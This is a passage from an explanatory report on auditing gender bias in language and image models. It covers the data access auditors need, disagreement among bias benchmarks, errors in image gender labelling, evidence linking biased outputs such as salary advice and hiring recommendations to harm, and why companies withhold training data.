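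The post-training data should come next, including the preference pairs and the origin of any generated answers. For OLMo 2 32B, Liu and colleagues list 1.6 billion tokens of post-training data out of 4.6 trillion, or less than 0.04%, so an auditor could classify all of it by type of request and by the gender of the people in the answers. The preference pairs would show whether human or AI raters tended to choose the answer about a woman. In OLMo 3, these pairs may matter less than the example answers, because the increase at the preference-tuning stage is so uncertain.

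Retraining is the only one of these that can establish a cause. It requires saved versions of the model, the exact order of the data, the training code and the optimizer state (the training program's record of its recent adjustments). A company would not have to hand these over if it agreed to run the experiment itself, several times, with changes the auditor specified. For OLMo 3, for example, someone could balance the genders in the example answers and repeat only that stage of training. If the odds of a female character still doubled, the imbalance in those answers would not be the main cause.

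Raw pre-training data is the hardest to release and, on its own, explains the least about a particular skew. Auditors still need it to find abusive images or to learn what a filter removed. To study a model's answers, they would often do better with a search tool that counts phrases in context, or with a sample of the training passages that most resemble the prompts.

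## Whether gender bias tests agree with one another

An auditor with full access to a model and its data would still need a test to measure bias. When Biderman and colleagues retrained language models on text with the pronouns swapped, they measured the effect with two tests, WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs. If a third test had shown more bias after the change, they could not have learned which result to trust from access to the model and data. Some researchers think such conflicts are common because tests of "gender bias" measure different things. If so, an auditor could explain how a model got its score without knowing whether the score was a good measure of bias.

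Recent evidence supports these critics on one practical point, that a single test can't reliably show which of several similar models is most biased. The reason tests rank the models differently is less certain.

### Different meanings of "bias"

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many were vague or inconsistent about what bias was and whom it harmed. Thirty papers cited the unfair allocation of things like jobs or credit as a reason for the research, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. Some measured stereotypes and assumed these would lead to unfair decisions later. Another 23 gave a vague reason for the research or none.

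Papers about the same task often defined bias differently. In machine translation, one researcher might count how often a program translates doctors as male, while another checks whether it makes more mistakes in sentences about women. A program could do well on one measure and badly on the other. Blodgett and colleagues concluded that many of the techniques were not comparable.

The review predates ChatGPT, and it compared the papers' aims and methods, not their scores. Tests that define bias differently could still rank models similarly if some models were more biased than others in every respect.

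### Ten tests on the same ten models

In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) checked whether gender bias tests agree with one another. They rebuilt ten tests from their designs and ran them all on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. The tests covered 40 occupations and had 12 to 40 items each, 268 in total. Each model answered every item three times, for a total of 8,040 queries.

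BBQ, the question-answering test, and BiasAsker, which asks for comparisons between groups, were saturated because the models nearly always gave a neutral answer such as "unknown" or "equal". The one clear exception was Gemini 3 Flash, which answered "equal" on only 45% of BiasAsker's items, compared with a median of 98%.

The researchers put the results of the other eight on a common scale. Positive scores mean that a model favoured men or followed a stereotype, and negative scores mean that it favoured women. The "size" column shows the average of the models' scores with their signs removed, and the "direction" column shows the average with the signs kept.

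| Test | What the model does | Average size | Average direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describes invented people | 0.57 | +0.57 |
| Hiring | Chooses between two equal candidates | 0.39 | −0.37 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | 0.38 | −0.38 |
| WinoBias | Interprets pronouns | 0.27 | +0.27 |
| OpinionQA | Answers a survey about work | 0.19 | +0.19 |
| Reference Letters | Writes letters of recommendation | 0.14 | −0.04 |
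| BOLD | Continues a text, scored for positive or negative tone | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes yes-or-no decisions about people | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Guey and colleagues report that all eight tests detected bias, because every confidence interval for the average size lies above zero. This is weak evidence, since an average that ignores signs can't be negative, and even random variation around zero will push it above zero. The evidence is much stronger for the first five tests, whose direction stayed the same in at least 95% of the resamples. For Reference Letters and Discrim-Eval, the direction stayed the same in only about half.

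### How the researchers measured agreement

To compare rankings, the researchers ordered the models by the size of their bias on each test and calculated Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between several rankings. It is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if they cancel out completely. In this invented example, three tests rank four models from most biased (1) to least biased (4):

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Total |
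|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |

If the tests agreed, one model would collect all the low ranks and another all the high ones, so the totals would be far apart. W compares the actual spread of the totals with the largest possible spread:

W = S / S for identical rankings

S is the sum of the squared distances between each total and the average total, which here is 7.5. The distances are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so S is 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25, or 3. If the three rankings were identical, the totals would be 3, 6, 9 and 12, and S would be 45. W is therefore 3/45, or about 0.07.

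The real study also produced a W of 0.07, so the tests agreed no better than random rankings would. Random rankings rarely give a W of exactly zero, so the researchers shuffled the ranks 20,000 times to see what chance alone would produce. With eight tests, the shuffled rankings had an average W of 0.12, and 83% of the shuffles gave a W at least as high as the real one (p = 0.83).

Either Mistral Large or GPT-5.2 could look fairer to a buyer, depending on the test. Mistral Large had the largest bias of all ten models on four tests, including WinoBias (0.83), but scored zero on the hiring test. GPT-5.2 had the smallest bias when describing people (0.16) but one of the largest in hiring (−0.62).

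Claude Sonnet 4 refused every hiring question because it would not choose based on names alone. The researchers left it out of the rankings, which covered only nine models. With so few models, W had to exceed 0.23 to be statistically significant, so the study can rule out strong agreement between the tests but not weak agreement.

Ranking the models by the direction of their bias instead of its size, from most favourable to men to most favourable to women, raised W to 0.21 (p = 0.09). Guey and colleagues attribute this to a lean that several tests share, but a lean that was the same for every model wouldn't change their order. The tests may therefore agree slightly on which models favour women most, though the result could also be chance.

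### Noise or different kinds of bias

Rankings can also disagree because each test is too short to produce a stable ranking. The researchers split each test's items in half and compared the model scores from the two halves. The reliability score is 1 if the halves match perfectly. It was 0.57 for WinoBias and 0.56 for the hiring test, but 0.11 for BiasLab and 0.04 for OpinionQA. A different set of questions would probably have changed most of the rankings.

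The tests may disagree because leading models are too alike for short tests to separate, or because the tests measure different kinds of bias. To distinguish between these explanations, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. If similarity were the only problem, adding very different models should make each test more reliable and bring the tests' rankings closer together.

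Reliability improved for several tests, from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas, from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab and from 0.04 to 0.13 for OpinionQA. BBQ also began to separate the models, because the weaker ones gave stereotyped answers. But agreement between tests stayed at chance level. Across the six unsaturated tests that the researchers ran on both groups, W was 0.13 for all 16 models and 0.11 for the six weaker ones alone. The weaker group scored as more biased on only two of those six tests.

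The researchers conclude that the tests probably measure different things, while acknowledging that this isn't proof. The case is weaker than it looks, because most of these tests were still unreliable after the change. Unreliability limits how closely two tests can agree, even if they measure exactly the same thing:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

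For Marked Personas and BiasLab, that is √(0.71 × 0.22), or about 0.40. Reference Letters and Discrim-Eval had no usable reliability with either group of models, so there was no reason to expect them to agree with any other test. The check did not include the two most reliable tests, WinoBias and hiring, because the researchers never ran them on the weaker models.

Rebuilding the tests for this study may have changed how they work, and nobody has yet compared the results with those of the originals. All the questions were in English. The researchers wrote one of the tests, BiasLab, but removing it barely changed the result (W = 0.08). In a separate paper, *BiasLab* (2026), the test's results leaned the same way in all 12 languages on each of six workplace topics. A test can therefore give consistent results across languages and still rank models differently from other tests.

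The researchers repeated the study for social class and age. The rankings for class again agreed no better than chance. The rankings for age agreed slightly (W = 0.32, p = 0.012), but this result was based on seven models and was no longer significant once the researchers excluded the tests that barely distinguished between the models.

### Larger comparisons

A study with more models has a better chance of detecting agreement. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 tests of ability and safety on 53 models. They asked whether two tests of gender bias rank models more similarly than the gender and race scores from a single test do, as they should if gender bias were a single property.

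On average, the correlation between gender and race scores from the same test was 0.72 higher than the correlation between scores from different tests of the same bias. Since no correlation can exceed 1, different tests of the same bias can't have had an average correlation above 0.28. The gap was similar for older models (0.66) and newer ones (0.78).

A high correlation between race and gender scores within a test could be real, since a developer who trains a model to avoid one stereotype probably trains it to avoid others. But that wouldn't explain why different tests of gender bias agree so little. Desai and colleagues point out that weak agreement doesn't make any of the tests bad, because bias may have several parts that aren't correlated.

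*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) reports a similar problem in reward models, the networks that score answers during post-training. The study tested 16 of them on WinoGender, which compares versions of a sentence with different pronouns, and StereoSet, which compares stereotyped with anti-stereotyped sentences. One model, ArmoRM, showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns but preferred the stereotyped sentence in about two thirds of StereoSet's gender items. Across the models, the sizes of the biases on the two tests correlated at 0.38 (p = 0.15), which could be chance or a modest real agreement.

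Their results also show how a combined score can hide gender bias. Another reward model, Skywork-8B, scored almost neutral on StereoSet overall because it preferred stereotypes about gender and occupation but avoided those about race and religion.

### What a good BBQ score shows

BBQ matters more than most tests because developers still report it. Desai and colleagues checked 11 model releases from 2025 and 2026 and found that three included a BBQ accuracy score. For two of these, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, BBQ was the only bias test the developer used.

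But across the 53 models, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. A model that names a person when the text gives no answer may be relying on a stereotype or may have misread the text. A newer model can therefore score higher by misreading less often, even if its stereotypes haven't changed.

BBQ's separate bias score has a different weakness, which Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, describes. On questions with too little information, the score is:

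bias score = share of wrong answers × (2 × stereotyped share of those answers − 1)

Havinga tested six "decision models", language models that choose between fixed options so that other software can act on the choice. Perplexity's pplx-decider named a person in 8% of the ambiguous gender questions, and 81% of those answers followed the stereotype. Its score was 0.08 × (0.81 − 0.19), or 0.05. Kev named a person in 13% of the questions and followed the stereotype in 59% of those answers, for a score of 0.02. The two scores are almost the same, although pplx-decider followed the stereotype much more often when it named a person.

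Saturation also depends on how people use a model. IBM's granite-switch named a person in answer to 61% of the ambiguous questions through its decision interface but only 9% through its text interface. An auditor who used only the text interface might have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

### Women favoured in decisions, stereotyped in stories

Guey and colleagues found that the direction of bias varied with the task, which may explain some of the disagreement between tests. When models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, they mostly chose women. The average score was −0.37, which means they chose women about 68% of the time if the score is the difference between the shares of men and women chosen. DeepSeek V3.2, MiMo V2.5 and Mistral Large were exceptions, choosing women and men about equally often. When the same models described people freely or interpreted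 pronouns, they followed stereotypes.

The researchers think the results depend on the format, with models overcorrecting when they have to make a decision but not in what they produce by default. Their evidence for overcorrection in decisions is thin. It comes from two tests they designed themselves, the hiring test and BiasLab. Discrim-Eval also asks for decisions but showed no lean, and OpinionQA forces a choice of answer but leaned towards men.

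Havinga's results independently support this pattern. In a much larger version of Discrim-Eval, with 9,450 questions per model, five of the six decision models were significantly more likely to give women the favourable answer, such as approving a loan or a visa. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, all five models that ever named a person mostly named the one who fitted the stereotype. Gerszberg and colleagues had also found that older models were more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé.

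The differences in Havinga's decision test were small, at most 1.5 percentage points in the average probability of a favourable answer. Changing the person from a man to a woman altered between 1% and 3.5% of the final decisions. It isn't surprising that a short version of the test didn't detect such a small effect.

Even on a single test, the result depends on what the auditor records. Havinga showed the models phrases written as if by children, with no clue to the writer's gender. When the choice was between "girl" and "boy", Cloudflare's clef-flash gave "girl" an average probability of 59%. But software acts on the most likely answer. Because the slight preference for "girl" was steady, "girl" made up 89% of the most likely answers that were either "girl" or "boy".

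### Models that differ from one another

Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, found that gender bias differs between models. A finding about one model therefore may not apply to the rest, which makes the choice of test matter more. They gave ten models from nine companies two tasks. In one, the model had to imagine who had written a childish sentence, such as one about a favourite doll or action figure. In the other, it rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

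Eight models showed a significant gender difference in at least one task, but the differences varied between models. In the writing task, two models attributed masculine sentences to girls more readily than feminine sentences to boys, three did the reverse, and five showed no significant difference. In the abuse-rating task, GPT-5.5 gave average ratings of 6.1 to the abuse of a man and 1.0 to the abuse of a woman. DeepSeek V4-Flash rated everything 7, and two other models rated everything 1.

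The two tasks also produced different results for the same models. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Fable 5 showed a significant difference only in the violence task, while DeepSeek showed one only in the writing task. An auditor who used just one of the tasks would have missed a significant difference in at least one model.

Counting significant results makes the models look more alike than they are. Claude Fable 5 counts as biased because it rated torturing a man 5.1 and torturing a woman 5.0, a difference that hardly matters compared with GPT-5.5's gap of five points.

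Havinga used versions of both tasks and got a more uniform result on violence. All six decision models rated it as more acceptable against a man than against a woman. The studies differ in their models, wording and scoring, so they don't show whether decision models really are more alike. The writing task gave no clear general pattern across the studies. None of Havinga's six models had a statistically significant asymmetry on that task after correction for the number of tests.

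Discarding refusals can hide unequal treatment here too. Bolzoni and Capraro left refusals out of their averages, but Claude Fable 5 refused to rate the abuse of a woman in 16 of 50 attempts and never refused when the victim was a man.

### Errors in counting women and men in pictures

Programs that label gender in generated pictures make mistakes that can change a test's result. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, compared seven such programs with human labels. They generated 6,000 pictures with three models, and two people labelled each picture. The labellers could not judge gender in about 12% of the pictures because these showed no visible face, no person or more than one person.

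The researchers measured bias as the gap between the numbers of men and women for each prompt, averaged over 100 prompts. A score of 0 means every prompt produced an even split, and 1 means every prompt produced only one gender.

| Who labelled the pictures | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3 | Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.752 | 0.730 | 0.631 |
| FairFace | 0.763 | 0.726 | 0.596 |
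| CLIP | 0.686 | 0.701 | 0.600 |
| CLIP, confident labels only | 0.820 | 0.794 | 0.801 |

Standard CLIP made Stable Diffusion 3 look more biased than Stable Diffusion XL, but the human labels showed the reverse. The version in the last row discards any picture that CLIP can't label with at least 90% confidence. It overstated Dreamlike's bias by 27% and moved it from third place to second. Its labels were right 98% of the time, but it discarded about 81% of the usable pictures, and the rest were not typical. Seshadri and colleagues used the same threshold in their study of amplification, but applied it to both the training and the generated images, so some of the error may have cancelled out.

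Most of the programs were also less accurate for women. Face++, a commercial service, labelled 98.1% of men correctly but only 77.1% of women. The share of women an auditor would find is:

measured share = true share × accuracy for women + (1 − true share) × error rate for men

If a set of pictures is half women and half men, the program would label 0.5 × 0.771 + 0.5 × 0.019, or 39.5%, of them as women. The auditor would then report a bias towards men that came entirely from the labelling program.

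Lyu and colleagues built a better program that first removes pictures with no clear face or with several people. Its scores were within 1.3% of those based on human labels, but the researchers tested it on the same pictures they had used to find the problems. Auditors who study other image generators should still check a sample by hand.

### What two categories leave out

Even with human labels, Lyu and colleagues' bias scores count only men and women. In text tests, a model can give a gender in words, so no one has to judge it by appearance, but the scoring may still hide non-binary people. For example, Bolzoni and Capraro recorded "girl" as 1, "boy" as 0 and "non-binary" as 0.5, so a model that always answered "non-binary" would have the same average as one that answered "girl" and "boy" equally often.

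Such answers can be common. When a phrase had no gender cues, Jev, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe AI, called its writer non-binary 47% of the time. In the decision test, five of the six models favoured non-binary people over men about as strongly as they favoured women over men, or more strongly. A test limited to women and men would have missed both results.

### Choosing a model by its score

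Companies that buy AI systems increasingly ask which model scores best on fairness, according to Guey and colleagues. Regulators have also begun to require bias audits, for example of hiring tools in New York City. A single test can support the claim that a model treats women and men differently in a particular task, but not that one leading model is less biased than another in general.

The researchers suggest that anyone who wants a ranking should use far more questions, combine many tests or compare only models that are very different. Combining tests that lean in opposite directions can hide bias. GPT-5.2's average across the eight tests is −0.05, which looks almost neutral, but the model strongly preferred women in the hiring test. A company that wants to use a model to screen job applicants would do better to test each model on that task, using the company's own instructions and realistic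 applications, and to report stereotypes in free writing separately.

*Lost in Translation* (2026) warns that scores in two languages are comparable only if both versions of a translated test measure the same thing. A company can't assume that the model with the best English score will also be the fairest in Korean.

Access to developers' data would fix some of these problems. With a developer's answers to each BBQ question, an auditor could separate gender from race and age, and could see how often the model named a person at all. The model's answer probabilities would reveal preferences too small to show up in a few hundred answers. Training records might show whether a model does well on BBQ because its developer trained it on similar questions. Bolzoni and Capraro say they couldn't explain why their ten models differed because the companies withhold their training data, fine-tuning methods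 and safety measures.

Before they choose a test, auditors have to judge whether a preference for women in hiring is more harmful than a habit of writing about them in stereotypes. Company disclosures cannot settle that. Anyone can also write more questions without a company's permission. Guey and colleagues roughly estimate that ranking models this similar with a reliability of 0.8 would take about 38 questions instead of 12 for hiring, 248 instead of 40 for Marked Personas, and about 1,000 instead of 32 for BiasLab.

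## Whether bias scores predict harm to people

Even a reliable bias score doesn't show that a model has hurt anyone. Suppose a chatbot advises a woman to ask for $5,000 less than it would suggest to an equally qualified man. She loses money only if she follows the advice and the employer would have paid more. To estimate such losses from a bias score, researchers would need to know whether the score predicts what the model writes in real conversations, whether people act on what it writes, and how much they lose as a result.

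Short tests poorly predict what models write in more realistic tasks. People often follow biased systems, but few experiments on this have been about gender. None of the studies described here traced a real woman's lost job or lower salary to a biased output.

### Trick tests and bedtime stories

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) compares short artificial tests, which it calls "trick tests", with longer writing tasks. The short tests measure the probability a model assigns to a single word, such as a male or female word coming next in a sentence about a plumber. The longer tasks were bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for English learners.

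The researchers applied the same three measures to both kinds of task:

- neutrality = average of |male share − female share|
- skew = average of (male share − female share)
- stereotype = average of (stereotyped share − anti-stereotyped share)

In an invented example, a model makes 90% of nurses female and 90% of mechanics male. Its neutrality and stereotype scores are both 0.8, but its overall skew is zero because the skews for the two jobs cancel out.

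The first version of the paper, *Bias in Language Models* (2024), covered seven models, including three sizes of Llama 2. The middle size was the least biased of the three on every short test, but in only two of the nine realistic comparisons (three measures on each of three writing tasks). A size picked at random would be the least biased in three of the nine on average. Results on the writing tasks also agreed little with one another, so a good result on bedtime stories did not predict a good result on the English exercises.

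The published version extended the comparison to nine models and found no significant correlation between the short tests and the longer writing. But a moderate link could have gone undetected, because a correlation among nine models has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant if each model counts as one data point. The first version's models are also old, and the researchers wrote the prompts themselves instead of collecting them from users. Still, anyone who wants to use a short test in place of realistic ones should have to show that it works, and these results give no sign that it does.

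The longer tasks are closer to ordinary use, but they don't measure harm either, because counting the women and men in a story doesn't show how the story affects a child who hears it.

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) show how much a finding of bias can depend on the task. They first told four models to answer a knowledge quiz as a woman, a man, or a member of various ethnic or migrant groups. Accuracy differed significantly in only five of 720 comparisons between groups, and in only two after correction for the number of tests. In a second task, users gave their sex and asked whether their quiz answers were right. Wherever the difference was significant, the models approved women's answers more often than men's, even when the answers were wrong. The bias was much stronger when the researchers asked for salary advice.

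### Lower salary targets for women

For the salary task, Sorokovikova and colleagues asked models what starting figure to request for junior and senior jobs in five fields in Denver. They asked each model each question 30 times per group. Of 400 comparisons between groups, 111 (27.8%) were significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

Only 40 of the 400 comparisons behind that percentage concerned gender, so it is not a measure of gender bias. In every set of ten, one comparison was between women and men, six were between ethnic groups and three were between types of migrant. The researchers do report cases in which women received substantially lower figures than men. When they combined the traits that had drawn the highest and lowest advice, a "male Asian expatriate" received significantly higher figures than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons.

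*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* isolates gender and uses newer models. The larger of its two audits used 80,000 queries in which only the candidate's first name and pronouns indicated gender. The models recommended an average of $5,820 more for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the narrowest, at $1,594, so the average depends heavily on which models are included.

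The models also ranked 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. The odds of a higher ranking for remote or hybrid work were 2.3 times as great for women as for men, while the odds for company shares were about 0.6 times as great. In the smaller audit, which let the models write freely, 80% of mentions of childcare support appeared in advice to women.

Both studies observed biased advice and inferred the harm, because no real job candidate received the advice. A simple formula shows what is missing:

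average loss = gap in advice × share of women who follow it × share of the gap that employers would have paid

If 40% of women followed the advice and employers would have paid half of the difference, a gap of $5,820 would cost women an average of 5,820 × 0.4 × 0.5, or $1,164. If 5% followed it and employers would have paid a tenth, the average would be $29. The audit provides only the size of the gap, not the share of women who follow the advice or the share of the difference that employers would have paid. Its researchers cite decades of evidence that people's expectations before a negotiation influence the result. That evidence makes some loss plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

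### Reviewers who copied a biased recommendation

Researchers can more easily study whether people act on biased output, because they can control what each person sees. The largest such experiment on hiring, reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), studied racial bias, not gender bias, and all the candidates were men. Its 528 participants completed 1,526 usable rounds of a screening task. In each round, they had four minutes to read five invented résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were qualified, of whom two were white and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him.

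Choosing three of the four qualified candidates meant favouring one group or the other. A simulated AI system recommended candidates in most rounds. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

| AI recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Probability that participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
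| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Completely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Completely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants reproduced the bias almost exactly. The researchers based the moderate bias towards white candidates on how three real language models ranked résumés. Even participants who called the recommendations poor followed them to some extent. When the system recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants became about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates.

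This is strong evidence that a human reviewer doesn't necessarily stop a biased recommendation from taking effect. But the qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could agree with the system without choosing a clearly worse one. A recruiter who has to work with the person hired might resist more, especially if one candidate were clearly better. Wilson and colleagues observed changed decisions, but the applicants didn't exist, so we can only infer that real people would lose jobs.

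The experiment tested racial bias because earlier work had found larger racial than gender disparities when AI screens résumés. Reviewers would probably defer to a gender-biased model too, but the experiment can't show how much. Such bias wouldn't always disadvantage women, since several résumé audits found that models favoured them.

### Opinions and essays that moved towards the AI's bias

People may also absorb a bias while writing. In two experiments with 2,582 people, described in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) had participants write about public issues with an assistant that suggested how to continue, and biased its suggestions towards one side. In a survey afterwards, the participants' own opinions had moved towards that side. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed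 Study Finds* reports that the shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text. Warnings about the bias didn't prevent the shift, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

The experiments covered topics including the death penalty, fracking and voting rights, but apparently not gender. They showed a change in attitudes but did not measure harm. People may also hold firmer views about women and men than about fracking, which would make those views harder to change.

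In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) studied gender by asking 123 university students to write a career plan for a fictional graduate, using biographies that were identical except for the name and pronouns. Some students had no AI, some had an assistant with instructions to ignore gender stereotypes, and some had one with hidden instructions to follow them.

The researchers used a classifier to calculate what share of each essay's sentences described independence or achievement rather than warmth or cooperation. They also checked whether the graduate's own gender made up more than 60% of US workers in the recommended job.

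| Help with writing | Achievement sentences, essays about men | Achievement sentences, essays about women | Essays recommending a stereotyped job |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Neutral assistant | 68% | 64% | 39% |
| Biased assistant | 72% | 48% | 71% |

The biased assistant changed how students described women but had no significant effect on how they described men. A developer who looked only for exaggerated praise of men would have missed the problem. None of the 42 students who used this assistant reported noticing anything unusual.

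Hossain and colleagues suggest that a neutral assistant may even reduce stereotyping, but the difference between 45% and 39% could easily be chance (p = 0.66). The neutral assistant also recommended mostly male-dominated jobs to everyone when it wrote essays by itself.

People in the experiment produced biased text, but the graduates were fictional, so any harm is inferred. Students may just have copied the assistant's sentences, so their essays don't show that their beliefs changed. The assistant's bias was also extreme. When it wrote alone, 63% of its sentences about men were about achievement, compared with only 29% of those about women. With neutral instructions, the same model's figures were 61% and 59%. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Wambsganss and colleagues in which an assistant with no measurable bias had no measurable effect on students' writing. It is still unknown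 how much of an ordinary model's weaker bias people pass on.

Changing the model may not be enough to change what people write with it, either. Hossain and colleagues also cite Baumler and Daumé (2026), in which people's stories remained stereotyped even when the AI's suggestions went against the stereotype.

### Whether stereotyped output is itself a harm

Some researchers think it is a mistake to wait for evidence of lost jobs or changed opinions before calling a model's output harmful. Blodgett and colleagues recommended treating representational harms as harmful in their own right. On this view, portraying women as incompetent wrongs them whether or not anyone acts on the portrayal. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* similarly calls it discrimination when a model's advice assumes that a particular woman values flexible hours because she is a woman, even if more women than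 men do.

Lum and colleagues recommend tests that match real uses and that researchers can link to the harms they want to prevent. Without such a link, a developer might spend months balancing the pronouns in a model's bedtime stories while the model's salary advice stayed biased.

One common argument that stereotypes are harmful does depend on evidence about their effects. In a University of Washington statement (2024), Aylin Caliskan, who worked on both the hiring experiment and earlier audits, argues that bias "significantly shapes our perceptions of race and gender and society", as well as causing hiring discrimination. Experiments can test this claim about perceptions. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, concluded that the growth of online images makes gender bias significantly worse, but those images came from sources such as Google and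 Wikipedia, not from generative models.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan extended this research to age and to language models in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025). In that study, ChatGPT wrote résumés for hypothetical workers and made the women younger and less experienced than the men. The résumés show how a stereotype could put older women at a disadvantage, but no employer used them to reject a real applicant.

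Another approach is to ask people which stereotypes they consider harmful. The testing company Giskard (2026) analysed more than 650,000 stories by 23 models in ten languages and found over 1,500 unusually frequent associations between personal characteristics. A panel of people and the models themselves then rated how harmful each association was. These ratings separate offensive patterns from trivial ones better than a count can, but they are opinions about harm and don't show whether anyone was harmed.

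The case for calling the output itself a harm is strongest when a single output demeans someone, because that person can point to it. The case is weaker for a skew that appears only across a thousand stories, none of which is objectionable alone. But a lack of proof that biased outputs have later effects is not good evidence that a biased model is harmless, because a small loss to each of millions of users could matter a great deal in total and still be too small for most experiments to detect.

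### What it would take to trace one woman's case

If the output itself is the harm, a saved copy may be enough to prove it. To show that an output caused her to lose money or a job, a woman would need the output, the version of the system that produced it, the decision it affected, and evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Who has this evidence depends on how she encountered the system.

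| What she needs | She asked a chatbot for salary advice | An employer used AI to screen her application |
|---|---|---|
| The output | She has it if she saved the conversation; the AI company may have a log | The employer or its software supplier may have it; she usually never sees it |
| The version, settings and hidden instructions | The AI company | The supplier and the AI company, and perhaps the employer |
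| The decision | She knows what she asked for; the employer knows what it offered her and others | She knows the result; the employer may know who decided and why |
| What would have happened otherwise | Nobody has a record | Nobody has a record |

In the salary case, the AI company knows what the chatbot advised but not what the woman earned. The employer can compare what it paid women and men but can't see that a chatbot suggested she ask for less. Only the woman knows both the advice and her pay, and she doesn't know what the chatbot would have told a man. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* points out that this makes the bias especially hard for users to notice.

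A job applicant screened with AI knows even less. She may have only a rejection email, which need not mention AI. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) argue in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* that more transparency could help applicants act when a system discriminates against them.

Saving the conversation might not be enough to reproduce the output. Sorokovikova and colleagues warn that a chatbot with a memory may already have stored a user's sex and background from earlier conversations. The woman's question could therefore look neutral while the model was also using information she had given it months before. Repeating the test fairly would require that stored information and the same version of the model.

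With all of this, the AI company could repeat the question several hundred times, changing only her gender. The result would be a probability, because models vary their answers. The four models in the larger salary audit had effect sizes (Cohen's d) from 0.14 to 0.56. If the recommendations follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen figure for a man would be higher than one for a woman about 54% of the time at the smallest effect size and 65% at the largest. These figures combine several occupations, so the difference might be clearer within one job. Even so, a man could easily have received the same advice.

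Nobody can rerun the human decision in the same way. A recruiter who has already rejected an applicant can't read her résumé again as if for the first time, and may not know how much the AI's recommendation mattered. An experiment with other recruiters could estimate the average effect. Suppose it showed that recruiters using a biased tool would reject 300 of 1,000 women, but only 250 if the tool had treated the same women as men. The bias would have kept at least 50 women from getting an interview, but no one could tell which women they were. Each of the 300 rejected women could show only about a one-in-six chance that she was among them.

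## What access developers could give auditors and what the law requires

Much of the evidence that a rejected applicant would need already exists, but the employer, its software supplier or the AI company holds it. Companies have reasons to keep it private, some of them good, but most are reasons not to publish it, and auditors don't need it to be published. As of December 2026, the law requires companies to publish some information about their training data, but hardly any of it concerns gender.

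### Why companies withhold information

Developers find a good mixture of web pages, books and code by training many trial models, which is expensive. A rival who knew the mixture would save that money. xAI relied on this argument when it sued California in December 2025 over a law on training data. It called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI has since argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). California's legislature had already accepted part of this argument when it drafted the law. The bill at first required a description of each dataset, but the legislature changed that to a "high-level summary", recognising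 that a developer's choice of datasets might itself be proprietary, according to an article from the law firm ECJ Law.

The argument is much weaker for gender. A rival would learn almost nothing about how to build a better model from the fact that women appear in 10% of a company's pictures of engineers.

Copyright is another reason developers don't disclose their training sources, because authors and artists could use a list of sources to work out whom to sue. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025) reports that in December 2025 an OpenAI representative urged California lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data. The representative wanted lawmakers to focus on particular uses of AI, such as deepfakes. A company that names its sources when its competitors don't takes on a legal risk that they avoid,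 so voluntary disclosure is unlikely to spread.

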